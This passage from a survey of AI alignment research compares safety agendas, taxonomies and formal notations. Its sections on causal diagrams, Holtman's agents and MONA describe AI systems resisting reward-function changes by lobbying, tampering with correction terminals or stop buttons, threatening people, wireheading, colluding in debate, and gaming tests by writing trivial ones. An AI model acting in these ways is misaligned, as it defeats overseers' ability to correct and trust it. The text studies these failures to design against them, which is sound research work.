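The column adds up to 128 pairings of an agenda with a problem. The first three problems account for 79 of them, or about 62%. Of those three, the reviewers think debate would help with fooled supervisors and with values that are hard to specify.

Most of the low numbers at the bottom of the table reflect the reviewers' decision to leave out policy and governance, rather than neglect of those problems. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the previous edition, warns that the problem of incomprehensible plans therefore does not appear at all, and that the figures for dangerous capabilities, careless competitors and fairness have large margins of error. Davidad's own answer to careless competitors is a worldwide limit on computing power, enforced by monitoring, and the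 table would not include people working on it, however many there were.

Three agendas count towards the problem of competitors, though none of them would stop a careless company from releasing a dangerous system. One defends training data against poisoning, and another makes safeguards hard to remove from models that anyone can download. The third, from AE Studio, searches for overlooked methods that make models both safer and more capable, which might give such a company less reason to skip safety work.

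Even the zero is misleading, because the review has an entry for "guaranteed-safe AI", a family of work that includes Davidad's proposal, but the reviewers did not mark it as addressing the problem. Davidad proposed that people check a specification written in a formal but readable language, and that software then verify that the plan meets it. The specification would be far simpler than the plan, much as a list of requirements for a bridge is simpler than the engineering drawings.

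Corrigibility is a better candidate for a real gap, because it is plainly a technical problem and staying correctable is half of what AI control is supposed to achieve. Four of its six agendas are in the theory section, and the other two are attempts to rethink what people should be aligning. But here too the coding misses some work. The review lists an experiment on whether language models resist shutdown under miscellaneous evaluations, without linking it to a standing problem.

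The high numbers can also mislead, because they count what projects intend to address, often as guessed by an outsider. Alex Altair, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, corrected his own entry in a comment on the 2024 edition. He said his project was meant only to help people understand most of the problems listed against it, not to solve them, and that the reviewers had given it the wrong target case. At least five of the 26 agendas on fooled supervisors are evaluations, which test whether models deceive people, hide messages or underperform on purpose. A good test for deception is valuable, but it adds as much to the count as a method that fixes the problem.

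The table also gives every agenda equal weight, so it is a poor guide to where the field's effort goes. The learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical programme with an estimated three full-time researchers, has three marks. More than 100 people work on safeguards that block harmful outputs while a model is running, and these have two. Iterative alignment, the largest effort, has none because, as the reviewers put it in 2024, it implicitly questions the framing behind the list.

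One reader told the reviewers not to publish, because the length of the list would fool people into thinking there had been a lot of progress. The reviewers disagreed, but they opened the 2024 edition with a warning that "activity is not the same as progress". A low count is a good reason to look at a problem, and the next step is to check whether anyone is working on it under another heading.

The counts also depend on how finely the reviewers divide the tree. All four agendas on fairness are in a section on multi-agent systems that was added in 2025. If the reviewers had treated that section as one agenda, the count would have been one for the same research. In 2024 they had noted that much of the most interesting work ended up under "miscellaneous", which suggested that their categories were wrong or that a tree was the wrong structure for the field. In 2025 they kept the tree but changed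 its main division. It used to separate controlling models from understanding them, and it now separates black-box methods from methods that examine a model's internals.

### Other ways of making a list

One alternative is to use software to derive the categories from the literature. Jan Kirchner, Logan Smith and colleagues tried this in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022). They collected papers and forum posts about alignment, used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its content, and had an algorithm group texts with similar numbers. They settled on five groups, which they labelled agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. They also trained a classifier that could find relevant papers missing from their collection.

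In this method an algorithm groups the texts, but people still choose the texts, the number of groups and the labels. The method's main weakness is that similar wording is a poor guide to similar purpose. A proof about debate and an experiment with human judges serve the same proposal but share little vocabulary, while a proposal and a hostile review of it share a lot. The method also misses work that nobody has written up. Better language models have not obviously solved the wording problem. Arb Research tried automated clustering for the 2025 review but abandoned it because the results were poor.

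Expert consensus is a second way to make the inventory. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from industry, universities and governments. They sorted research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, again begins with assessment and development. It divides development into specifying what a system is for, building it, and verifying that it works as specified.

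A large group with different interests has to accept these categories, so they leave out most of the rivalry between proposals. Nearly everyone can agree that developers should specify, build and verify their systems. Debate and Bengio's Scientist AI are both ways of developing a trustworthy system, but Debate trains systems to win arguments, while Scientist AI tries to avoid giving a system any goals. A government planning a balanced research budget may not need to know about this difference, but someone trying to merge the two proposals does. The International AI Safety Report, on which the 2025 consensus drew, is even less like a list of proposals. It summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do and what risks it brings, so it discusses safeguards mainly in connection with risks.

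*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah, Alex Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sets out how the company hopes to prevent severe harm from AGI. It distinguishes four sources of harm: people misusing a system, a misaligned system acting against its developers' intentions, honest mistakes, and structural risks that arise when many people and systems interact, with nobody at fault. The plan deals with the first two.

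To prevent misuse, developers would test for dangerous capabilities and then restrict access to them, secure the model against theft and monitor how people use it. The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to build an aligned model, using what the company calls amplified oversight to judge the model's work and robust training to make good behaviour carry over to new situations. The second is to use monitoring and access controls to limit what the model could do if it is misaligned despite these efforts. Interpretability and estimates of the model's uncertainty support both lines, and developers would use the results in a safety case.

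This plan is an integrated programme in which each technique has a specific role. It uses debate as a form of amplified oversight to supply a training signal, and does not depend on debate to catch a model that has learned to hide its aims. None of the other lists shows how proposals depend on each other in this way, so this plan is the most useful of them for combining proposals.

However, the company decides the categories, and they suit a company that already builds large models and employs teams for oversight, interpretability and monitoring. Research aimed at replacing such models doesn't fit naturally into any of them. The plan also assumes that AI capabilities will improve fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power and effort. That rules out the sudden jump Soares expects, and with it most of the work he considers important. Arb Research made a related point when they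 admitted that their own section on interpretability was not "conceptually clean". They referred readers to strong frameworks by others, including DeepMind's, but said these were not useful for describing what people actually do.

*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) lists the projects and mentors at four AI safety fellowships and tags each with its research themes. Mentors indirectly decide the categories by choosing what to supervise. The list shows where the field is investing in new researchers, but it leaves out work that is too long, secret or difficult to give to a newcomer.

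### A template for one entry

All these lists help readers find proposals, but combining proposals also requires knowing what each one assumes and what would show that it does not work. The shallow review has no fields for either, though some of its entries do state assumptions. Its theory of change for iterative alignment is almost entirely a list of assumptions, including that deception is hard for a model without practice. The template below has a row for assumptions and uses debate as the example.

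| Field | Entry for debate |
|---|---|
| Threat model | People reward answers that they cannot check, so a system learns to be persuasive whether or not it is right |
| Mechanism | Two systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner, so each gains by exposing the other's errors |
| Assumptions | Lies are harder to defend than to refute; the judge can follow the decisive line of argument; the debaters are about equally skilled and do not collude |
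| Evidence | A proof about perfect players; an image experiment with a program as the judge; a 2025 study in which debate helped judges assess controversial claims |
| Cost | Training and running two debaters, plus the judges' time |
| What would refute it | On questions with known answers, judges make more mistakes as the debaters become more skilled |

The last row is the hardest to fill in. If judges do badly with weak debaters, supporters can reply that better debaters would have found the winning argument, so the entry is about how judges' accuracy changes as debaters become more skilled. The test also has to use questions whose answers the experimenters know, while debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Some failures would only narrow the proposal's scope. If researchers found a class of obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can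 feasibly find, debate would be unreliable for questions that allow such arguments but might still work for the rest.

Filling in the assumptions can also reveal a conflict that isn't visible from a single label. The shallow review labels debate as aimed at the worst case, in which AI systems may coordinate in unexpected ways. But two debaters that coordinate could agree not to point out each other's errors, and debate would then stop working. Either debate needs a separate protection against collusion, or the label overstates what debate can handle.

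Entries for amplification and recursive reward modelling would have nearly the same threat model as debate but different assumptions, since these two methods depend on breaking the work into easier parts. A funder who wants proposals that really differ could compare the assumptions row across entries, then ask Hubinger's questions about alignment and cost for each one. As Altair's correction suggests, a proposal's inventors are the obvious people to fill in most of its entry, but a critic should write the last row.

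## Describing different proposals in one notation

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues drew many of the leading proposals as causal influence diagrams, which show what each system decides, knows and gets rewarded for. The diagrams can reveal differences that are hard to see in written summaries, such as whether a system can affect the human feedback it learns from. Decision analysts had long used similar diagrams to help people choose well. In the newer use, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes as the reverse, researchers predict what a system will do once developers have trained it to pursue an objective.

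### Ordinary reinforcement learning as a diagram

A diagram has three kinds of node. Squares are decisions, diamonds are utilities (the quantities the agent tries to maximise), and circles are chance nodes, which cover everything else. A solid arrow means the first node directly affects the second. A dotted arrow into a decision is an information link, which means the agent knows the first node's value when it decides. The agent can base a decision only on nodes with an information link to that decision.

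Suppose developers train the holiday planner by ordinary reinforcement learning. The diagram starts with a circle, S₁, for the state of the world at the first step, including which rooms are free and what the planner has already booked. A solid arrow runs from S₁ to a diamond, R₁, because the reward depends on the state. A dotted arrow runs from S₁ to a square, A₁, because the planner looks at the state before it acts. The state and the action produce the next state, so solid arrows run from S₁ and A₁ to a new circle, S₂. The pattern repeats for each step the planner takes, and the planner's goal is to maximise the sum of the rewards.

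This version assumes that the planner already knows how its actions change the world and how much reward each state brings. If it doesn't, two more circles represent the unknown facts, one with arrows to the later states and the other with arrows to the rewards. The planner then also needs dotted arrows from past states and rewards, which are its evidence about those facts. If it sees only part of the state, such as a website's list of free rooms, separate observation nodes supply its information.

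The basic diagram also assumes that the rule for calculating rewards never changes, but in practice the planner might be able to alter the computer system that contains the rule. Everitt and colleagues therefore draw a second version, with a node for the rule at each step. The planner can now earn more reward by finding a better holiday or by wireheading, which means changing the rule. One solution is for the planner to simulate possible futures and score them all by its current rule, so that rewriting the rule does not improve a future's score.

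Readers can look for incentives by following the solid arrows. If a path runs from a decision through some node to a utility, the agent may have a reason to control that node. The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues calls this an instrumental control incentive. It proves that, in diagrams with a single decision, no system that fits the diagram has the incentive if there is no such path, and at least one does if there is. A path is therefore a warning that needs checking, since the arrows do not show how strong an effect is or whether using it would benefit the agent.

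### Two ways to learn what people want

Reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning both add a node, θ, for the human's preferences, but they connect it differently.

| Question | Reward modelling | Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Where do preferences enter? | θ affects the human's feedback, and the feedback determines the reward | θ determines the reward directly |
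| What does the human's contribution affect? | Later rewards | The next state of the world, and what the agent learns about θ |
| Who sees the reward? | The agent receives the reward model's scores | The human knows what each state is worth, and the agent never sees the rewards |
| What can the agent influence? | The state, and through it the feedback behind later rewards | The state, and through it the human's later actions, but not θ |

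The last row shows the most important difference for safety. In reward modelling, a path runs from the planner's first action to the next state, then to the parents' feedback, and then to a later reward. The planner could increase its reward by proposing early itineraries that teach the parents to rate glossy hotels highly, since those are easy to find. The other diagram has no such path, so if the planner tricked the parents into booking a dreadful resort, its reward would be only the resort's actual value to them.

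However, the second diagram has this advantage by assumption. Its diamonds represent the true value of the holiday to the family, which no computer can measure. A working planner would have to use an estimate, and the diagram has no node for one.

Recursive reward modelling has the same diagram as ordinary reward modelling. Everitt and colleagues treat the earlier AI helpers as part of the process that produces feedback, because drawing them as separate agents complicated the diagram without adding much insight. This simplification is reasonable for comparing the method with other proposals, but it hides how the helpers' mistakes might build up.

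### Removing an incentive by changing a path

A question-answering system earns reward when its answer matches the truth. The answer can affect the truth when the question is what a company's shares will be worth next week, though not when it is what a photograph shows. If a trusted system predicts a share price of zero, the company may quickly go bankrupt, and the system then gets full reward for its accuracy. In the diagram, a path runs from the answer to the state of the world and from there to the reward.

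Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle removes this path. It is rewarded for predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Everitt and colleagues draw two copies of the world, the actual one and a counterfactual one that shares its background causes. Of the two worlds, the answer affects only the actual one, and only the counterfactual one has an arrow to the reward. Because the reward compares the answer with the counterfactual world, the system has an incentive to be accurate but none to make its prediction come true.

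*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, later used the same notation to predict the effects of a training method and then tested it. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking (earning high reward in ways the designers would not want) that takes several steps to produce the reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action has paths to all later rewards. Under the *MONA* method, each action earns only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The system then has an incentive to control the present state, the immediate reward and the approval, but nothing after that.

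In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured score was high and its code was poor. The new method gave a lower measured score, but the code did much better on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues also found that multi-step reward hacking could return if the approval depended on the actual results of an action. This fits the diagram because such approval restores a path from later states to the reward.

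The approval node still has a path to the reward, so the model can gain by misleading its overseer. The method also removes only the incentive that this training creates, so a model could still cheat because of something it learned elsewhere. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that the notation describes a system's incentives but does not create new ones. Developers still have to make the change in the software and check that the model's behaviour changes too.

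### Debate and amplification

In the diagram for debate, the two systems' statements are squares in different colours. They all lead to a circle, the judge's verdict, which leads to two diamonds, one for each system's reward. Because the rewards depend on the verdict, training can proceed without waiting for the facts, which is useful for questions such as how to have a healthy climate in a hundred years.

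Each system has an incentive to influence the verdict, but the arrows do not show whether true or misleading arguments do this better. The central hypothesis of debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, is about how the judge responds to the statements, so two people could agree on every arrow in the diagram and still disagree about whether debate is safe.

In amplification, the new model is rewarded for matching an estimate of the correct answer that a person produces with the current model's help. The new model's answer is drawn as a square and the estimate as a circle, with no arrow from the answer to the estimate.

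Debate and amplification compete for the same role, but debate rewards a system for changing the judge's mind, while amplification rewards it for matching a target it cannot influence within a single round. In the next round, the new model becomes the helper, and its answers go into the next estimate. A model that planned across rounds could therefore influence later targets, and the diagram would need a second round to show that path.

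### What the diagrams leave out

Causal influence diagrams treat a system as an agent that understands its situation and chooses well. Everitt and colleagues chose this view because many safety problems come from powerful optimisation. They acknowledge that it gives little insight into bounded rationality (the limits on what a system can work out) or inputs designed to fool the system. A planner that books the wrong week because it misreads a timetable has the same diagram as one that never makes a mistake. The view also suits some systems better than others. For example, a large collection of narrow AI services may have abilities that none of its parts has, without being a single agent.

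The diagrams also leave out training accidents. Developers often stop training a system before they release it, and after that it receives no rewards. Everitt and colleagues assume that it will keep acting as if it were pursuing the reward it had in training. That assumption is false when inner alignment fails. A planner that has learned to favour whichever resort the parents clicked on last has the same diagram as one that pursues what its training rewarded.

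*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) develops causal models that may help with bounded rationality, because memory and thinking in them can be limited and consume resources. The models can also be joined into larger ones, which would be useful for combining proposals. So far they cover only one agent, so they can't describe debate, and the paper's worked examples are about household saving and investment.

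Researchers can also draw the wrong diagram. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from *Agent Incentives*, in which a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The system may push users towards extreme opinions, because extreme users are easier to predict. The proposed solution was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that the diagram has no path from the user's changed opinions to the reward. But if developers build the model from past clicks, its predictions depend on how people react to recommendations, and the system will adapt to how its posts influence them. The diagram is the same whether or not the model is built this way, so it cannot show that the system is safe.

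Christiano raised another example with the researchers, a system in which an "actor" chooses actions on the advice of a "critic" that predicts their rewards. The diagram has to show both parts as agents. If it shows only the critic as an agent, with accuracy as its goal, which seems natural, it shows no incentive to influence the world, although the system as a whole is clearly trying to get more reward. But the path test applies only to diagrams with one agent, so it can't be used on the correct diagram.

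Kenton and colleagues propose finding the agents by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a mouse that usually goes right because the cheese is usually there will start going left if the experimenters move the cheese and the mouse has a chance to learn this. A thermostat does not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. By the same reasoning, a frozen AI model is usually not an agent on its own, but the model together with its training process is.

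One procedure adds nodes for how each part of the system works, including the agent's decision rule, and tests which of these nodes affect the others. The extra nodes reveal the ambiguity in the recommendation example. However, in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the human and the robot share one reward, the procedure wrongly identifies them as a single agent.

### One diagram for a safe agent and an unsafe one

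Koen Holtman found another limit when he tried to draw his own safety mechanism. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes an agent with an input terminal that people can use to replace its reward function when they find a mistake. The agent might try to prevent or manipulate the replacement.

Holtman's example is an agent that runs a car factory. At first, each petrol car earns it 2 points and each electric car earns 1. Later, people decide they prefer electric cars and change the value of a petrol car to −2. At each step the agent can make ten petrol cars, ten electric cars, or nine petrol cars while lobbying against the change. Lobbying therefore loses it 2 points per step, since it makes one fewer petrol car. But each step of delay gains it 10 points, because ten petrol cars earn 20 before the change and ten electric cars earn 10 after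 it. An ordinary agent therefore lobbies if doing so delays the change for long enough, and an agent that is powerful enough at lobbying prevents the change altogether.

The safer agent receives compensation when people change its reward function. The amount is the total reward it could have expected under the old function, minus what it can expect under the new one. For example, ignoring the model's discount on later rewards, if the old function would have brought 200 more points and the new one will bring 100, the agent receives a one-off reward of 100 points. It therefore has nothing to gain by delaying the change, and in Holtman's simulations of this factory it never lobbied. In a more complicated version, where people could respond to a faulty agent by disabling its petrol equipment, it sometimes lobbied.

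Holtman drew the safer agent as a causal influence diagram and found that the diagram also fitted the ordinary agent. For both agents, the reward depends on the terminal and the rest of the world, so the arrows are the same. The safer agent's compensation is in the reward formula, which the arrows do not show. A comparison based on this diagram alone would not distinguish an agent that lobbies against correction from one designed not to.

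### Separate diagrams for learning and planning

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) uses two diagrams to describe an agent. One shows a learning world, where the agent acts and builds up a record of what happens. The other shows a planning world, which the agent constructs from that record to decide what to do next. The agent finds the action that earns the most reward in the planning world and then performs it in the real one. Designers can deliberately make the planning world differ from reality, and the two diagrams show exactly where it differs.

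He applied this to the input terminal. Suppose an agent earns a point for every paperclip, and its planning world is an accurate copy of the real one. It can make ten paperclips, or it can try to use the terminal to enter a new function that gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points per step. Even a 1% chance of success would make the second option far more attractive. In the safer design, the planning world uses the terminal's current reward function for all future steps. In the diagram, the arrows to later rewards start at the present terminal signal instead of future ones, so the agent gains nothing by changing the future signals. In the real world, people can still enter a new function, and the agent will use it the next time it plans.

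This agent behaves in the same way as the safer agent of 2020, but its safety mechanism is now visible in the arrows. The paper also uses the two diagrams for other mechanisms, including these two:

- A short planning horizon means that the planning world ends after a fixed number of steps, although the real world goes on. The agent then has no reason to start schemes that pay off later than that.
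- Safety interlocks stop the agent in the real world when somebody presses a button, when a time limit runs out, or when the reward it expects rises so high that it may have become dangerously powerful. The planning world leaves these interlocks out, so the agent has no direct reason to disable them.

Holtman points out that one agent could have all three mechanisms. Its planning world would last a fixed number of steps, use the present reward function throughout and contain no interlocks. This is easy to see in the diagrams because each mechanism changes a different part of them.

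They do not show that the mechanisms will work at their old settings. The third interlock compares the expected reward with a fixed limit. A shorter planning horizon adds up fewer rewards, and a new reward function may use a different scale. Either change could make the limit too high or too low, so engineers who combined the mechanisms would have to set it again.

The arrows do not remove some indirect incentives. An agent may plan to threaten people into making paperclips, and its threats will work better if it first blocks their access to the stop button. It might also take the terminal apart for scrap metal, which Holtman addresses by putting the terminal far from the factory and providing scrap near the factory.

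Separate diagrams also clarify some of the earlier proposals. In Holtman's account of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent estimates the human's reward function from the human's actions and plans with its latest estimate. The preferences in the planning world therefore come from human behaviour, much as they do in reward modelling, and the two proposals are more alike in practice than they appear in their single diagrams. Holtman's version of the counterfactual oracle has a planning world in which people always see a blank screen. This makes learning difficult, because real users see answers and the system has no record of the situation it must predict. Armstrong's design avoids this problem by occasionally hiding the answer from real users.

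### Control theory and the alignment control stack

All these diagrams start from what an agent wants. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control, instead starts from a system whose state changes over time and provides methods for keeping it within bounds. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that control theory should be central to AI alignment. He thinks safety researchers too often report results about particular models without the mathematics needed to generalise them, and do too little work on whether different safeguards can operate together.

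Perrier proposes an "alignment control stack" of ten layers to address the second problem. Each layer has things people can measure and things they can adjust, such as the examples below.

| Layer | Something to measure | Something to adjust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | Power use | Processor voltage and speed |
| 2. System software | Memory use | What each program may access |
| 3. AI framework | Size of the training updates | A cap on their size |
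| 4. Model architecture | Number of parameters | Which parts to remove |
| 5. Training process | Errors on unseen data | Training data and objective |
| 6. Behavioural output | Toxicity of answers | Output filters |
| 7. Interpretability and explanation | Effect of altering an internal part | The part itself |
| 8. Preference and reward | Human ratings | Reward model |
| 9. Multi-agent and social | How often agents cooperate | Incentives and communication rules |
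| 10. Societal impact | Reports of harm | Laws and audits |

The stack helps identify how one safeguard may affect another. Vertical links connect different layers. For example, poor training data in layer 5 can undermine a good output filter in layer 6. Horizontal links connect safeguards in the same layer, or separate AI systems that interact.

Perrier gives a small mathematical example of a vertical link. Let w be the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and let u be the adjustment at each step. The weights change according to wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + noise. A safety score, such as the toxicity of the model's answers, is yₜ = c·wₜ + noise, where c is a fixed list of numbers for how much each weight contributes. The goal is to keep y close to a target without making large adjustments. The standard solution in control theory is to estimate the weights from the noisy scores and then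 choose the adjustment as if the estimate were correct. In a system this simple, no other method balances these two aims better on average.

Unlike the causal diagrams, this approach includes the size of each effect, the noise and the cost of intervening, so an engineer can calculate how well two layers work together. But the example takes c, the connection between weights and behaviour, as known, and finding that connection is the hardest part of the problem. Developers can read their own model's weights exactly, so they do not need to estimate them, but they do not know c. In a real language model, that connection is also far too complicated for a fixed list of numbers.

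Perrier considers the objection that AI models, with their billions of parameters, are too complex for such methods. He replies that much of control theory deals with uncertain systems, and that even an approximate model can provide useful limits on risk. That is true if the real system stays within the uncertainty the approximate model allows for, but nobody yet knows how to check this for advanced AI. Perrier leaves realistic, workable models of AI agents to future research, along with the analysis of deception and collusion, and safeguards with proven guarantees across several layers. Most of the controls in the top layer are laws and institutions, for which he offers no equations.

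He does not translate the individual proposals into equations either. His mathematics for two interacting systems with separate objectives would suit debate in principle, but someone would have to write down how the judge responds to arguments. For now, the stack mainly shows where a proposal acts. Debate, for example, belongs in several layers because it is a way of training models, a source of reward and a contest between two systems.

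### Choosing a notation

The best notation depends on the question. A single causal influence diagram is the quickest way to see whether a system could gain by influencing something it should leave alone, such as the judge in a debate or the parents' feedback. Holtman's two diagrams are better when the safety of a design depends on a difference between what the agent learns and what it plans with. Engineers who already have several safeguards can use the stack to check which might interfere with each other, and its equations become useful once they have measured how the parts respond. Complexity theory offers another shared language, for comparing how hard a problem each method could solve in principle.

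A single diagram is usually enough for a first comparison of unfamiliar proposals, if it includes the formula in each reward node. With those formulas, a reader could have told Holtman's two agents apart. It also helps to ask the inventors of each proposal to check the arrows, since a missing arrow can make an unsafe design look safe.

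## Comparing proposals on the same criteria

A diagram can show how two proposals differ, but not which is better. To find that out, researchers have to assess both on the same criteria. Some of these comparisons rest on one person's judgement, some on mathematical proof and some on experiments. Judgement covers the most proposals and experiments the fewest, but experiments depend least on assumptions about how people and AI systems will behave.

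### A scorecard with four criteria

Besides outer and inner alignment, Hubinger judged his eleven proposals on two kinds of competitiveness. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. He included these criteria because a proposal can be safe and still be useless. For example, a team that builds nothing causes no accidents but doesn't make anyone else's AI safer.

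Debate and microscope AI show how the criteria apply to two very different designs. In Hubinger's version of debate, the debaters can question earlier copies of each other and inspect each other's internal computations for signs of deception. In microscope AI, people study a model instead of letting it act. The model learns only to predict data, and people stop if they find that it has begun optimising, which means searching for ways to achieve some goal.

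| Criterion | Debate with transparency tools | Microscope AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Good if honest, helpful advice is the likeliest way to win; bad if some true positions are harder to defend, perhaps because the argument has more parts | Probably fails in the limit of perfect prediction, where the best predictor may contain a deceptive optimiser |
| Inner alignment | Each debater gains by exposing bad reasoning in the other, but one has to defend an answer it does not believe, so training cannot simply forbid deception | People halt the model if they find any optimisation, but predicting what a clever person would do may require some |
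| Training competitiveness | Similar self-play worked well for Go and StarCraft, but a human judge limits the amount of training data | Predictors are competitive to train; working out what they have learned may not be |
| Performance competitiveness | Very strong in theory | Perhaps enough for a few important decisions, but no help with fine motor control or large numbers of small decisions |

Most of these entries are conditions rather than a plain pass or fail, so two people could accept the whole table and still rank the proposals in opposite orders. For example, someone who expects advanced AI mainly to help with a few big decisions might choose microscope AI, but someone who expects it to do most people's jobs would not.

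Scoring proposals by how many criteria they pass would also be a mistake. Microscope AI probably fails on outer alignment but could still be safe if the check works, because people would halt the model before a deceptive optimiser could cause harm.

Most of the eleven already combine a training objective with a separate check, and nine of them name the check in their titles.

| Proposal | What training rewards | Check |
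|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Success in an environment that favours cooperation and honesty | People inspect the finished model |
| Imitative amplification, first version | Matching a person who consults the model | The person and model inspect it at intervals |
| Imitative amplification, second version | The same | Inspection is part of the training objective |
| Approval-based amplification | Approval from a person who consults the model | Inspection is part of the training objective |
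| Microscope AI | Accurate prediction | People look for any optimisation |
| STEM AI | Solving problems in science, engineering and mathematics | People look for thoughts about anything else |
| Narrow reward modelling | A reward model's scores in one domain | People inspect both models, and the agent halts in unfamiliar situations |
| Recursive reward modelling | A reward model's scores, with AI help for the human judge | Inspection is part of the training objective |
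| Debate | Winning | The debaters inspect each other |
| Amplification with reinforcement learning | Matching the person, and helping that person succeed at a task | Inspection is part of the training objective |
| Amplification alongside reinforcement learning | Matching the person, and helping that person predict a second agent | Inspection is part of both agents' training, and developers discard the second agent |

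The two versions of imitative amplification have the same objective and inspector but use the inspector's findings differently. If the inspector checks the model only at intervals, the model may become deceptive between checks and learn to hide it. If the findings are part of the training objective, which Hubinger calls relaxed adversarial training, training steadily pushes the model away from deception from the start, but the model may also learn to pass the inspection without being safe. Scores given separately to an objective and a check may therefore not hold when a framework combines the two.

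Five of the eleven proposals rely on relaxed adversarial training. If that technique does not work, all five lose their main protection against inner alignment failures, so they are less varied than their names suggest.

### What a limited judge could settle

Proof can replace judgement on one narrow question: how hard a problem each method could solve if training worked perfectly. Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a fast algorithm, H, which reads a question q and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. On its own, H can settle only problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If an AI system supplies evidence, x, H only has to check it. The question is true if ∃x. H(q, x), which means "there is an x that H accepts", and the problems H can settle this way form the class NP.

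Debate adds an opponent. Alice chooses x to make H return 1, and Bob then chooses y to make it return 0. The question is true if

∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y),

or "there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts". Suppose a family asks whether any route will get them home by Sunday whatever goes wrong. Alice names a route, Bob names a set of disruptions, and H checks whether that route works under those disruptions.

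| Alice's route (x) | Ferry strike | Road closed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mountains | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Railway | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If Alice names the coast, Bob wins by naming the ferry strike. If she names the railway, he has no winning reply, because every entry in that row is 1. That row makes the formula true. A single 0 in it would make the formula false, and Bob would win by naming the disruption in that column. Either way, H looks at only one entry, even if the table has more than a trillion columns, as it would with 40 connections that might each fail.

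More rounds let H settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. If she correctly says there are four below 8, she has to claim three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob points to that half, Alice has to divide it again, and they continue until she is claiming that a single number, perhaps 15, is prime. H checks that number, and Alice loses. Four rounds of halving are enough for 16 numbers, and a hundred for 2¹⁰⁰. Debate reaches PSPACE when the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question.

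### Complexity classes for the other proposals

Hubinger extended this analysis in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumes that the human can solve any problem in P but nothing harder, the models can be arbitrarily capable, and the human can consult them during training. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in that class, the human has some strategy that makes every optimally trained model answer correctly.

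| Proposal | First result | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a person | P | P |
| Debate | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Imitative or approval-based amplification | PSPACE | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | PSPACE | EXP |
| Market making | EXP | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | NEXP |
| Amplification or market making with pointers | R | R |

EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, which include all of PSPACE and probably more. NEXP contains problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and R contains every problem that some program can solve in finite time. Proposals reach R only if people and models can exchange pointers to texts of unlimited length, which no real computer could store.

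The correction for amplification came from a better proof. Hubinger's proofs have the human and the model simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that writes symbols on a tape. At first he put the whole tape into each question, so the tape had to be short enough for the human to read, which limited the result to PSPACE. In the improved proof, each question is about which symbol one cell of the tape holds at one moment. The answer depends on a few cells a moment earlier, and the human can ask the model about those. The questions stay short because even an exponentially large number of steps can be written in a modest number of digits. A commenter sketched this argument, and Hubinger, who was already working on a similar one, agreed that he had understated amplification.

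The listed classes are lower bounds. Each proof shows that one strategy works, but a better strategy might solve harder problems. Basic debate is an exception, with PSPACE as its upper bound too, because a program with a modest amount of memory can search all possible debates one at a time.

For the other proposals, a low class may only mean that nobody has yet proved a higher one. In his May 2020 overview, Hubinger thought debate might be more capable than recursive reward modelling, because debate with cross-examination reached NEXP and recursive reward modelling was known to reach only NP. By the end of July, recursive reward modelling was known to reach EXP, although the method had not changed. Hubinger had also warned in May that the difference might be very small in practice, because no real model can be arbitrarily strong.

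Readers of the 2020 post disagreed about what such results imply for real training. One argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P in practice, so no real system could play these games perfectly. Because the usual safety arguments for debate and amplification assume perfect play, they would not show that a real trained system is safe. Another replied that the classes are an analogy, since they describe how difficulty grows with problem size, while people have limited resources. A person can solve a small logic puzzle from a class much harder than P but cannot multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. Hubinger accepted that results about perfect play need not carry over to real models, and thought researchers would need guarantees that also hold when play is imperfect.

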